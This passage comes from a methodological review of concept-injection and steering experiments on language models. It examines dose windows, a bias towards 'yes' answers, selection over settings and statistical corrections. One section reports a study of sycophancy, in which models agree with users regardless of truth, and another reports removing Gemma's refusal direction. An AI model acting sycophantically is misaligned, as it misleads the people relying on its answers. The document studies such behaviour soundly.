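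The informative document is not a neutral way to bring out a hidden ability either. In Llama 3.3 70B, it raised false positives to 97% and cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where 50% is chance. In Qwen, one of the best prompts, with 84% accuracy, combined a question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient with a block of meaningless Latin.

### A window in the process or in the readout

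A narrow window of self-reports could arise because the internal signal produced in response to the injection appears only within a certain range of strengths. Alternatively, the signal could vary smoothly over a much wider range, and the window could come from the readout because the scored answer changes in only part of that range.

One way to tell these apart is to keep the injection fixed and change something that affects how the model reports it. Macar and colleagues did this by removing Gemma's refusal direction, a direction in activation space that separates responses to harmful and harmless requests. They suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts or internal states.

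| Experiment | Injection, held fixed | Change | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Layer 37, strength 2 | Refusal direction removed | 10.8% → 63.8% of answers | 0% → 7.3% |
| *Latent Introspection*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 21 to 42, strength 20 | Informative document added | 0.3% → 39.9% probability | 0.2% → 0.8% |

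In both cases, an injection went from producing few or no reports to producing many. Most of the new yes answers came in trials with an injection, so the models must already have carried usable information about the injection. A low score at a given strength is therefore weak evidence that the process is inactive at that strength. A failure to find any effect could mean that the dose was too small for the chosen readout.

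In Gemma, then, much of the lower edge comes from the readout. Removing the refusal direction raised full success at strength 2 from 4.6% to 24.1% with the same vector. The top gate's response fits this account, because it falls gradually from zero strength onwards, while the answer has to cross from "no" to "yes". Detection and readout overlap somewhat, since the gates help hold back the report and are also part of the detection circuit. Removing the refusal direction may therefore have altered detection too. In the most comparable test on four other models, the gain at strength 2 was smaller, and in OLMo 3.1 32B it was negligible on average.

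Macar and colleagues got a similar effect by training a single constant vector, added to the output of one layer, to make Gemma report injections correctly. On 100 concepts held out of training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points and full success by about 55, with no false positives. The pattern of which injection layers worked best stayed largely the same, which suggests that the vector mainly amplified an existing process, although training could have created part of the ability.

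The upper edge is harder to explain. It comes partly from the scoring, since the judge for Gemma, like Lindsey's, rejects incoherent answers. It can also move with the model's tendency to refuse. Without its refusal direction, Gemma produced degraded text at higher strengths, so the researchers focused on strength 2 for that version. Removing the direction therefore made reports possible at a lower strength but also lowered the strength at which the text degraded, so the whole window seems to have shifted downwards.

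In Lindsey's dust example, the model wrote a readable sentence but did not report a thought, so a loss of coherence may not fully explain the missing report. The detection process may have failed at that strength, or it may still have been working while the push towards writing about dust was stronger than the push towards answering the question.

*Latent Introspection* cannot settle this, because its main experiments used one strength per model. Finding out requires measuring the internal signal and the answer together at strengths beyond the window. For some of their tests, Macar and colleagues estimated detection from the first token alone, weighting each possible first token by how often answers that began with it were detections. Repeating this estimate at closely spaced strengths from 1 to 16, and recording the gate's activation and the judge's score at each, would show which of the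 three fails first. The weights would need to be measured again at each strength, because an answer that begins with "Yes" usually continues sensibly at strength 4 but may become repetitions of the concept at strength 8.

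## Windows produced by a general shift in the model's answers

If an injected vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, the model can start to report injected thoughts once the injection is strong enough, without having detected anything. A low false-positive rate does not rule this out, because it is measured on trials without an injection, where the shift is absent.

### How a shift on every question can look like detection

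Let L be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If these are the only two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Suppose that L starts at −4 on the detection question and at −10 on a factual question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and that the injection adds the same amount to both.

| Shift added to L | "Yes" on the detection question | "Yes" on the factual question |
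|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 98% | 12% |

At a shift of 4, the model claims to detect a thought in half of the trials but would say that humans can breathe underwater in only about 1 in 400. An experimenter who samples 50 answers to each question would probably conclude that the injection has no general effect. If the model's text breaks down at a shift of about 7, detection appears in a narrow window, within which the answers to the factual question hardly change. Comparing logits would reveal the general shift, since the logits for both questions have moved by the same amount.

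Asking the model to name the concept gives limited protection against a general shift toward "yes". Once the model has said "yes", a vector that is still active can lead it to produce the concept word. The answer then contains a report followed by the correct concept, in the order that Lindsey's judge requires.

### The yes/no test in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues looked for such a shift in Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, added a concept vector to that sentence's tokens, and asked for a YES or NO answer. They tested 8 layers and 5 strengths, using ten concepts and ten sentences at each of the 40 settings. Without an injection, the logit of NO was 3.96 higher than that of YES, so they adjusted the model's accuracy for this preference. Chance accuracy is 50%. The last two columns of the table below give the average change in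 L across the five strengths.

| Layer | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 | Shift, detection question | Shift, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 97.3% | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | 49.6% | 51.6% | 54.7% | 59.6% | 70.1% | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | 50.6% | 51.5% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | 50.7% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 51.3% | −0.38 | −0.37 |
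| 30 | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.7% | 49.8% | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The model's apparent detection of injections at layer 0 from strength 2 upwards may reflect a general shift in its answers. The researchers repeated the test with factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat, and found almost the same shift. At layer 0 and strength 5, L rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across all 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the difference between them averaged −0.01 ± 0.03. The difference matters more than the correlation, which would be just as high if the shift on the detection question were twice as large at every setting.

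The 97.3% is also not the share of trials in which the model answered YES. Adding 3.19 to −3.96 gives an average L of −0.77, so the model still leaned towards NO.

The artefact has the features expected of a real effect. At layer 0, accuracy rises with every increase in steering strength and then levels off. At layer 4 the rise begins at a higher strength, and at layer 8 it is weaker. Checking for a graded dose-response curve would therefore not have exposed the artefact, and might have made it more convincing.

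The average shift stays close to −0.4 from layer 16 to layer 30, which is odd because an injection at layer 30 comes too late to have much influence on the answer. This steady shift may come from how the researchers measured the baseline, but that would not explain the large rise at layer 0. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) appear to report the same experiment again in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, so an independent replication would be useful. They also accept that the problem may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

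Llama 3.1 8B could still identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, so it had some information about the injection that its yes/no answer did not reflect.

### First-person and third-person questions in larger models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested Qwen at 15 layers and 5 strengths. For Llama, they tested 8 layers and based the main results on strengths 7 to 10. Claude 3 Haiku judged the answers, and the detection rates exclude incoherent ones.

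| Model | Highest detection rate | Lowest detection rate | Highest rate of correct naming | False positives without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 3.6% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 4.3% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

With so few trials, the true false-positive rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

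The researchers then injected vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions, most of which the models normally answer "no". For most of these questions, the models answered "yes" less than 3% of the time. The exceptions were whether Qwen has a special interest in fruits (22.7%) and, for Llama, whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%).

They also used the logit lens to look inside the models. When a model coherently denied detecting a thought, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times what it was without an injection. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly lowered that ratio. This is evidence against a uniform shift in these two models, and unlike a count of sampled answers, it doesn't require the model to say "yes".

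But the unrelated questions lack the story about a researcher who intervenes in half of the trials, so Lederman and Mahowald wrote comparison questions that keep more of it. In the third-person version, they steer the model while it reads a transcript of the experiment with another AI and judges whether that AI received an injected thought. The transcript contains no evidence either way. At many layers, the model reported an injection in the other AI about as often as in itself, and at some steering strengths more often.

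Qwen's first-person rate was clearly higher at layers 20 to 35 with strengths 5 and 6, so the researchers focused their later tests there. These are only 8 of the 75 settings in the sweep, although some detection occurred at every layer. A good part of the apparent range of detection therefore seems to come from a bias towards "yes" on questions of this form.

Even at these settings, Qwen made some false claims on the comparison questions. At layer 30 and strength 6, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, after the researchers had said they might give it that sensation. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It detected injected thoughts more often, at rates of roughly 30 to 60%. But before steering, the model may lean less strongly toward "no" on a question about injected thoughts than on one about a cow, so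 equal shifts toward "yes" could produce some of this difference.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between first-person and third-person answers as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this after finding that much of the gap came from prompt length, since the third-person prompt included the transcript and was much longer. When they gave the model an equally long prompt about itself, its reports at the early layers fell to about the third-person level. A short third-person prompt produced a far higher rate of reports than the long one, though the rate was often still significantly below that of the short first-person prompt.

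### Detecting something without knowing what

When Qwen reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. When asked to name a word without any steering, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, while Llama shows no such preference.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The model then guesses a common, concrete word unless the steering is strong enough to make it output the correct one. On this account, the model does respond to the injection, but naming the concept correctly is not evidence that the model identified it internally.

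Two further experiments support distinguishing the detection of an injected concept from naming it. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection changed little, but mentions of the injected concept fell sharply at layers 50 to 90. The researchers also measured how far into its answer Qwen guessed the concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. In a substantial share of the answers, the model committed to a position on detection with its first token.

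The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they look. The judge was instructed to accept any concept close in meaning to the injected one, so it counted most related guesses as correct. The remaining guesses would therefore be expected to have little to do with the injected concept. The dominance of one word and the delay before correct answers are still informative.

*Latent Introspection* found that some information about the concept survived after steering stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this need not contradict the content-agnostic account, because information can persist in the model without being available to whatever process detects the injection.

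If they are right, the window for fully correct reports depends on detection, the strength needed to steer the guess, and the strength at which the text breaks down. Correct reports could rise sharply just because the vector has become strong enough to replace "apple" with the right word.

### A loss of confidence

Lindsey considers a simple bias towards "yes", but also the possibility that injection might make the model less certain of every answer. L would then shrink towards zero whether it started positive or negative. If L halved, a question at −4 would move to −2 and one at −10 to −5, while one at +4 would move towards "no", to +2.

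If a model starts at "no" and can only answer "yes" or "no", a loss of confidence alone cannot raise its "yes" rate above 50%. Qwen's average of 53.9% at layer 30 is just above that limit. The highest rates in Gemma 3 27B are harder to explain this way, since it detected dozens of concepts in at least 90% of trials.

The evidence from other questions is mixed. Without steering, Qwen answered "yes" when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire could destroy diamonds. With steering, it said "yes" in 54.0% of trials for the first question and 51.5% for the second, close to the 50% that complete uncertainty would produce. But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without steering, so Qwen may have been unsure from the start.

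In *Latent Introspection*, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer. As in the breathing example, a large shift in the logits could still produce such a small change. The ambiguous questions are a better test, and there the probability changed by at most 8 points. On the detection question, injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80 when the prompt included the informative document. The same multiplication would raise the probability of "yes" on an ambiguous question from 50% to 99%. A uniform shift of that size is therefore unlikely, provided that some of the ambiguous questions started near 50%. Random noise of the same length as the concept vector had almost no effect on the probability of "yes".

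A loss of confidence also makes logits harder to compare. Suppose it halves L on both questions, and real detection adds 1 on the detection question. L then rises from −4 to −1 on the detection question, a shift of 3, and from −10 to −5 on the factual question, a shift of 5. Subtracting the factual shift from the detection shift gives −2, which hides the real signal. Comparison questions therefore need to start about as far from "yes" as the detection question does.

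### An unusual state or an injected thought

Even if a general shift does not explain the answers, the model may be detecting only that its state is unusual, rather than that its activations were altered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every injected trial in Lindsey's design is also an unusual one. Either kind of detection would therefore produce the same answers.

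To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt insists that the model is obsessed with a concept but its activations are left unchanged. At first, the model could choose only between reporting an injected thought and reporting no injection. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of injected trials, 48.5% of gaslight trials, and none of the ordinary control trials. The low rate for real injections may be partly due to the choice of layer, since other researchers reached about 38% at layer 37, which lies between two of the layers tested here.

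Calling a gaslight trial an injection is not clearly a mistake when the only alternative is that nothing happened. Singh and colleagues therefore offered "prompt manipulation" as a further option. The models still did not separate the two interventions reliably. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "No intervention" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
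|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The researchers count this as a failure because the model split its answers on injected trials almost evenly between the two interventions. In the table, however, when the model reported any intervention, it chose "injected thought" more often on injected trials (52%) than on gaslight trials (38%). This is weak evidence at most that it could tell the two apart, because results varied a lot between concepts and each model was tested at the setting where it detected injections best.

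Other experiments suggest that odd text does not trigger a report by itself. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with an unexplained word such as "Bread" and still found no false positives. Zou and colleagues put the concept word in the prompt instead of injecting its vector, and the model located it poorly. Both changes are much milder than twenty or so lines about an obsession, so these results weaken the objection but don't rule it out.

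The disagreement is partly about what should count as introspection. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own state as a state. A simple rule that triggers the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long would produce accurate reports without meeting that requirement. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change and is not just a direct translation of the vector into words. Under either definition, a generic anomaly detector is a real mechanism that could have a threshold and produce a genuine window, unlike a shift that makes "yes" more likely on every question.

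Localisation tasks avoid the general shift, but good performance on them does not show that the same model's yes/no answers are reliable. When Zou and colleagues labelled the positions with digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B named a position in 87% of trials without an injection, where the correct answer was "none". With an injection, it named the right position in 36% of trials, compared with 10% expected from guessing among the positions. The model can therefore be strongly biased towards reporting an injection and still have some information about where it is.

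### The comparison question at every dose

To isolate the effect on the detection question, an experimenter can run a comparison question with the same vectors, layers and strengths, then subtract its shift:

N(α) = [L_d(α) − L_d(0)] − [L_c(α) − L_c(0)]

Here L_d is the value of L on the detection question, and L_c is its value on the comparison question. A uniform shift keeps N at zero at every dose, as in Llama 3.1 8B.

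The difference between the two shifts, N, can reveal a window that the detection curve doesn't show. Suppose that at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, injection shifts the detection question by 0.5, 1, 4 and 6, and the comparison question by 0.5, 1, 2 and 5.5. The detection curve rises throughout, but N is 0, 0, 2 and 0.5, so the specific effect is concentrated at strength 4. An experiment that tested only strength 2 would have missed it. At high doses, the experimenter should also plot the combined probability of "yes" and "no", because the difference between them means little once the model is likely to say something else.

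Comparing injected trials with sham trials, in which nothing is injected, solves a different problem. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, scores detection as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the rate of "yes" with an intervention, F is the rate in sham trials, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A model that always says "yes" gets a d′ of zero. But if the injection itself raises "yes" on every question, H exceeds F and d′ is positive although the model has detected nothing. Replacing F with the rate of "yes" on a comparison question under the same injection would correct for that, as long as the two questions start at similar rates.

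Ferrara also argues for matching random vectors by how much they disrupt the model's output, since two vectors of equal length can disrupt it by very different amounts. This is difficult in practice, and the study fully achieved this match in only one of its eight open models. None of the eight distinguished real interventions from sham trials better than chance in their yes/no reports.

Running comparison questions at every dose takes little compute when the readout is a logit. Hahami and colleagues' detection test used 4,000 forward passes, so adding 20 comparison questions over the same grid would take another 80,000, about a tenth of what their localisation task needed. Sampled answers take more compute, because distinguishing a detection rate of 40% from a comparison rate of 29% with 80% power requires about 290 trials per question at each dose.

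The result also depends on which comparison question the experimenter chooses. Under steering, Qwen agreed in only 0.4% of trials that humans can breathe underwater, so subtracting that rate barely changes its detection rate at layer 30. Subtracting the rate for the question about hands would remove roughly half of it. Experimenters should therefore choose several questions before seeing the results, match them to the detection question in length, framing and starting margin, and plot the difference for each question separately.

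## Choosing the strength after seeing the results

Asking a comparison question at every dose can reveal a general shift towards "yes", but it doesn't protect against a result that stands out only because the experimenter tried many settings. Someone who tests 8 layers at 5 strengths and reports the best combination has picked one result out of 40. This inflates the reported rate and can produce an apparent window even when steering has no effect.

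### The best of forty settings

Take the earlier example of a true success rate of 2% everywhere and 50 independent trials per setting, but with 40 settings instead of 160. At a setting picked in advance, the chance of four or more successes (a rate of at least 8%) is only 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the 40 settings gets that far is

1 − (1 − 0.018)^40 ≈ 0.51

About half of all such searches therefore end with a best setting at 8% or more, while over nine tenths of the settings typically read 4% or less. Larger searches do worse:

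| Settings tried | Chance that the best one reads 8% or more | Average reading at the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 16% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 51% | 7.2% |
| 160 | 94% | 8.9% |

Choosing the best strength after seeing the results also inflates real effects. If five neighbouring strengths all have a true rate of 20% and each is tested with 50 trials, the highest measured rate will average about 27% and the lowest about 13%. A plateau then looks like a peak, and anyone who repeats the experiment at the "best" strength will probably get a lower rate.

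Agreement between adjacent settings is good evidence against luck. A grid of 8 layers and 5 strengths has 67 pairs of neighbours. In the example with a true rate of 2%, if the trials are independent, both members of at least one pair reach 8% in only about 2% of searches. But if the experimenter reuses the same concepts, prompts and random seeds at every setting, a combination that succeeds by luck at strength 4 may well succeed again at 4.5. Neighbours will also agree if the vector makes "yes" more likely on every question, so their agreement is evidence only against chance.

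*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering at each layer and picks the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect. It does this because the effect extends over neighbouring layers, but the rule also reduces the influence of a single lucky layer. In the 2% example, five neighbouring settings have 250 trials in total, and the chance that a given group of five averages 8% is less than one in a million. However, the rule can miss a real effect that occurs at only one layer.

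Running new trials at the chosen setting is an even simpler check. If the true rate is 2%, 50 new trials will reach 8% again only 1.8% of the time, compared with 99% of the time if the true rate is 20%. The new estimate should use only the new trials, because pooling them with the original ones brings back part of the bias. The pooled rate for the best of 40 settings averages 4.6% instead of the true 2%.

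### Rates among coherent answers

*Look Before You Steer* drops incoherent answers, which is another way of selecting results. If steering garbles 95 of 100 outputs and 3 of the other 5 say yes, the detection rate is 60% among coherent outputs and 3% overall. The first figure measures how often the model reports a thought when it can still write an answer, and the second measures how often this dose produces a usable report. The 60% is also based on only five answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%.

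More trials would narrow that interval but would not remove the selection bias, because the answers that stay coherent may be unusual. Suppose a model says yes in 10% of its answers at every dose, but its denials are longer and so become incoherent more easily. Once answers start to become incoherent, yeses would make up more than 10% of the coherent ones.

| Dose | "Yes" answers that stay coherent | "No" answers that stay coherent | Coherent answers per 1,000 | "Yes" among coherent answers | Coherent "yes" among all answers |
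|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 90% | 60% | 630 | 14% | 9% |
| High | 50% | 5% | 95 | 53% | 5% |

The model's tendency to say yes never changes, yet the rate among coherent answers rises fivefold with dose.

Researchers should therefore report both rates, along with the number of coherent answers at each dose, which can be very small. In one of the curves that Pinto accepted for analysis, filtering left only 8 of 200 paired items at the worst dose. Researchers can also select strengths partly by the size of the effect. For Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and peak detection reached 25%.

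A count of coherent answers is only as reliable as the test for coherence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a common detector that flags texts that are very short, repeat a word at least six times in a row, or contain a long run of one character. With one feature of Qwen3-1.7B at a strength of 500, the detector flagged none of the 96 answers. But the variety of words had fallen to 46% of its unsteered level, and only 12 answers passed a stricter test of phrase repetition and vocabulary variety.

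A search can make such errors more prominent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered 50 features at 5 coefficients each and looked for cases where a feature's usual vocabulary disappeared while the text stayed coherent. They had fixed the criteria before generating the 12,000 texts. One feature passed, but its output consisted of fragments such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". Because of the commas, no word directly followed itself, so the detector did not flag the output.

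Another check, which measured how improbable the text was under the unsteered model, also failed. Repetitive text passed because it is easy to predict, but the check rejected a feature whose steered text had really changed style, at least in a minority of answers. With a stricter detector, none of the 50 features passed.

A fresh sample would not have caught this error, because the same detector would have accepted the same kind of text again. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem outside steering. In its theoretical example, the benefit of choosing the option with the best predicted outcome is entirely illusory, even with split samples and unlimited data, because the prediction model is wrong in the region where that option lies. For steering, someone therefore has to read the outputs at the chosen setting.

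### A null result from a dose that was too weak

Testing only one dose avoids a search, but that dose may lie outside the window. This happened in *Same size, different mind*, a blog post by bamdad about concept injection in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had 216 injected trials (12 per concept for six concepts, with each of three random seeds), and none of the trials produced a correct report. The result was also 0 of 216 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where *Latent Introspection* had found a signal.

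The usual checks did not reveal the problem. There were no false positives without an injection or with random vectors, and the judge recognised an ideal report when given one. The problem became visible only when bamdad measured how much the injection changed the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. It was 0.012 for the concept vectors and 0.009 for random ones, so the injection had barely changed the output. The direction seemed fine, since the vector for "ocean" raised related words two to four times as much as a random vector did.

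bamdad had taken the dose from an earlier steering study, where it gave the strongest effect with coherent text. It was about 4 to 18 times weaker than the doses in Lindsey's experiments. The corrected dose was twice the length of the extracted concept vector, and bamdad fixed it before looking at any detection results. Coder-32B now reported the right concept in 5 of 216 trials (2.3%), again with no false positives in either control.

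The post gives a 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.8%, which is too narrow. A standard binomial interval for 5 successes in 216 trials is about 1% to 5%. Even that may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the trials were independent, although they involve only six concepts. If all five successes came from one concept, they would be weak evidence about the other five.

bamdad also replaced the judging service between the two runs, after an outage had turned some of the earlier grades into false negatives. The tiny KL divergence still makes the weak dose a good explanation for the first null result, but the rise from 0 to 5 may not be due to the change in dose alone.

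The corrected dose did not suit every model either. Converted into counts out of 216, the results for the chat-tuned models were:

| Qwen2.5 Instruct model | Coherent answers | Answers affirming a thought | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1 | 28 | 0 |
| 1.5B | 36 | 5 | 0 |
| 3B | 186 | 38 | 0 |
| 7B | 129 | 66 | 0 |
| 14B | 193 | 5 | 0 |
| 32B | 204 | 102 | 0 |

The smallest model gave only one coherent answer, so its zero is almost no evidence of whether it can detect injections. bamdad takes the row of zeros and the five successes in Coder-32B as a sign that the ability depends on post-training rather than size, but accepts that some of the gap could be luck. The difference between 5 of 216 and 0 of 216 has a p-value of about 0.06 in Fisher's exact test, which compares two success counts. Each model was tested at only one dose, so the 32B chat model might name the concept at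 a different strength.

bamdad deliberately did not sweep the strength, on the ground that changing settings until a positive result appears is fishing. The calculation for 40 settings supports that concern. But a sweep misleads when the experimenter reports only its best point, or stops as soon as something works. If the doses are fixed in advance and every result is published, testing more of them gives a reader more to go on. The corrected dose was itself a second attempt, made because the first had found nothing. What makes it defensible is that bamdad justified it by the size of the injection, without using detection scores.

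Testing a single dose is reasonable when earlier work has located the window in the same model and in the same unit. Without that knowledge, a null result at one dose could mean either that the ability is missing or that the strength was badly chosen. Cost was hardly an obstacle here, since the corrected runs cost about $20 in total. But a sweep needs enough trials per dose. At a true rate of 2.3%, 50 trials would produce no successes 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for 216 trials.

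### Tuning on one half of the questions

Researchers can search for a good strength and still get a fair estimate of its effect if they use different questions for the two steps. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) does this in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion whether or not it is right. The study tests whether ready-made vectors for roles such as a skeptic or a judge reduce sycophancy as well as a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers.

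The evaluation used 300 questions about philosophical opinions, each shown with the two possible answers in both orders. On half of the questions, set aside for tuning, the researchers steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with eight nonzero coefficients, four in each direction, and compared every result with those of ten random vectors at the same coefficient. They chose the coefficient at which the real vector's result was furthest from the random vectors' average in the predicted direction. They repeated this with five random seeds, fixed the coefficient chosen most often, and measured its effect on the test questions. The layer came from an existing library of vectors, so it was not part of the search.

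Random vectors had much less influence in Gemma than in Qwen. In Gemma, they shifted the sycophancy score by an average of −0.15, while the three critical roles (skeptic, judge and devil's advocate) shifted it by −0.52 to −0.71, or 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, the roles shifted the score by −1.70 to −2.27, but random vectors shifted it by an average of −0.76 and varied so much that the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. All of the role effects were statistically significant on the test questions. In Qwen, however, this mostly shows that steering changes the answers on new questions, and it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the role.

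Kelkar and colleagues kept tuning and test questions well separated, but not completely: between 12 and 15% of the test questions for each seed had also been used for tuning under another seed. They also ignored coherence when choosing the steering strength. For the pacifist role in Qwen, they ended up with a strength of 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth". After running 11 real steering conditions, they dropped four from the main analysis, a choice that no data split guards against. All four had reduced sycophancy, and the paper's appendix gives their results.

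The conclusions a held-out test supports depend on how its tasks, concepts and settings were chosen. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used separate calibration data to choose tasks, layers and strengths with a strong effect, and states that its experiment therefore tests how steering works when it is effective, not how often it succeeds. Zou and colleagues tested their settings on new words, but only with concepts from the 300 that had scored highest during calibration, so their test accuracies do not apply to concepts in general.

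For a claim about a narrow window, the test half should also include the strengths on either side of the locked one, because an effect confirmed at only one strength could come from a window of any width.

### Fixing the grid in advance

Preregistration means recording the doses, the readout and the criteria for success before seeing the results. The grid of doses has to be wide enough to contain the window. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tuned several steering methods on several models and most often selected the coefficients with the largest and smallest magnitudes available, 3.0 and 1.0. When the best value is at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie just outside it. Pinto registered a rule against this, requiring at least five doses that span a factor of four and include the midpoint. Pinto found that only one of 25 grids from an earlier study met the rule.

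Another option is to set the dose by a measurement that has nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjusted every vector until it changed the model's output on neutral prompts by a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11. For small pushes, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · c² · s

where c is the dose and s describes how sensitive the output is to that direction. A dose four times too weak therefore produces only a sixteenth of the KL divergence, which makes an underdosed experiment easy to notice. Their choice of dose could not favour the behaviour they were testing, because they never used the behaviour scores to make it. It is still a single operating point, however, so an effect with a higher threshold would go undetected. Registering several levels of KL divergence would address both problems.

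Luo and colleagues also worked out how many random vectors a test needs. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and correcting for three kinds of random vector triples it to about 0.03. Their threshold was 0.01, so even a perfect result would have failed. They therefore used 320 vectors of each kind. With ten random vectors, as in the sycophancy study, the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

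They also checked that a real effect could pass their test. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed every criterion in both models they used. Without such a positive control, a failed test could just mean that the criteria were impossible to meet. bamdad's positive control confirmed that the judge worked, but could not show whether the dose was high enough.

### Correcting for the number of settings

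If an experimenter tests each of 40 settings at the usual 5% level and none has an effect, about two will look significant. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. With 40 settings, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. In the example with a known background rate of 2%, meeting that threshold takes 6 successes in 50 trials, since 5 successes have a p-value of 0.003.

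*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows that the width of a window can depend on the correction for multiple comparisons. The study tested six strengths of steering an OLMo model towards and away from a category of story events labelled "social". At strength 4, the ordinary 95% intervals for both directions excluded zero, but after Holm's correction both p-values were 0.0549, just above the 0.05 threshold. Compared with no steering, only strengths 16 and 32 were significant in both directions. The correction covered the comparisons within each strength but not the choice among the six strengths, so the paper labels the full sweep descriptive.

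A milder alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses it for tests at many layers. It is suitable for identifying where an effect occurs, because a few false positives do little harm there, but a claim that rests on one best setting requires the stricter correction.

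Holm's correction can be too strict when neighbouring settings give similar results, because 40 similar tests give fewer than 40 independent chances of a false positive. A permutation test accounts for this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used one to check whether the largest difference in feature activity between two groups of texts could be due to chance. They shuffled the texts between groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time. In a steering sweep, the experimenter would repeatedly shuffle the labels "injected" and "not injected", using the same shuffle at every setting, and record the best result in the whole grid each time. The best result with the real labels then has to beat most of the shuffled ones.

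Some published effects are large enough that correcting for the number of settings tried matters little. Lindsey's best result with Claude Opus 4.1 was about 10 correct reports in 50 trials, against none in 100 trials without an injection. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.000009, which would remain significant after a correction for more than 5,000 settings. With 5 correct reports instead of 10, the p-value would be 0.004, and correcting for as few as 14 settings would make the result inconclusive.

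### Keeping to the plan

A preregistered choice can turn out to be a poor one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, preregistered layers 55 and 58 of Gemma 3 27B as its test sites. Later data showed the strongest effects at layers 58 and 60. The researchers scored the original layers anyway and recorded four near-misses. In one, removing the chosen layers' contributions shifted the model's preference by an average of −1.235, when the plan required −1.5 or lower. The steering prediction still passed, since steering at a strength of 3 reversed 18 of 66 errors (27%) and the plan required only 5%. The main text also reports the stronger layers, which is legitimate because readers can tell which results were planned and which came from looking at the data.

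*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) labels each registered prediction by whether it was tested as registered, tested in a different way, reported without a verdict, or not reported. Researchers could use the same labels for the doses in a steering sweep, so that a strength added after the first results, such as bamdad's corrected dose, appears in the table as a later addition.

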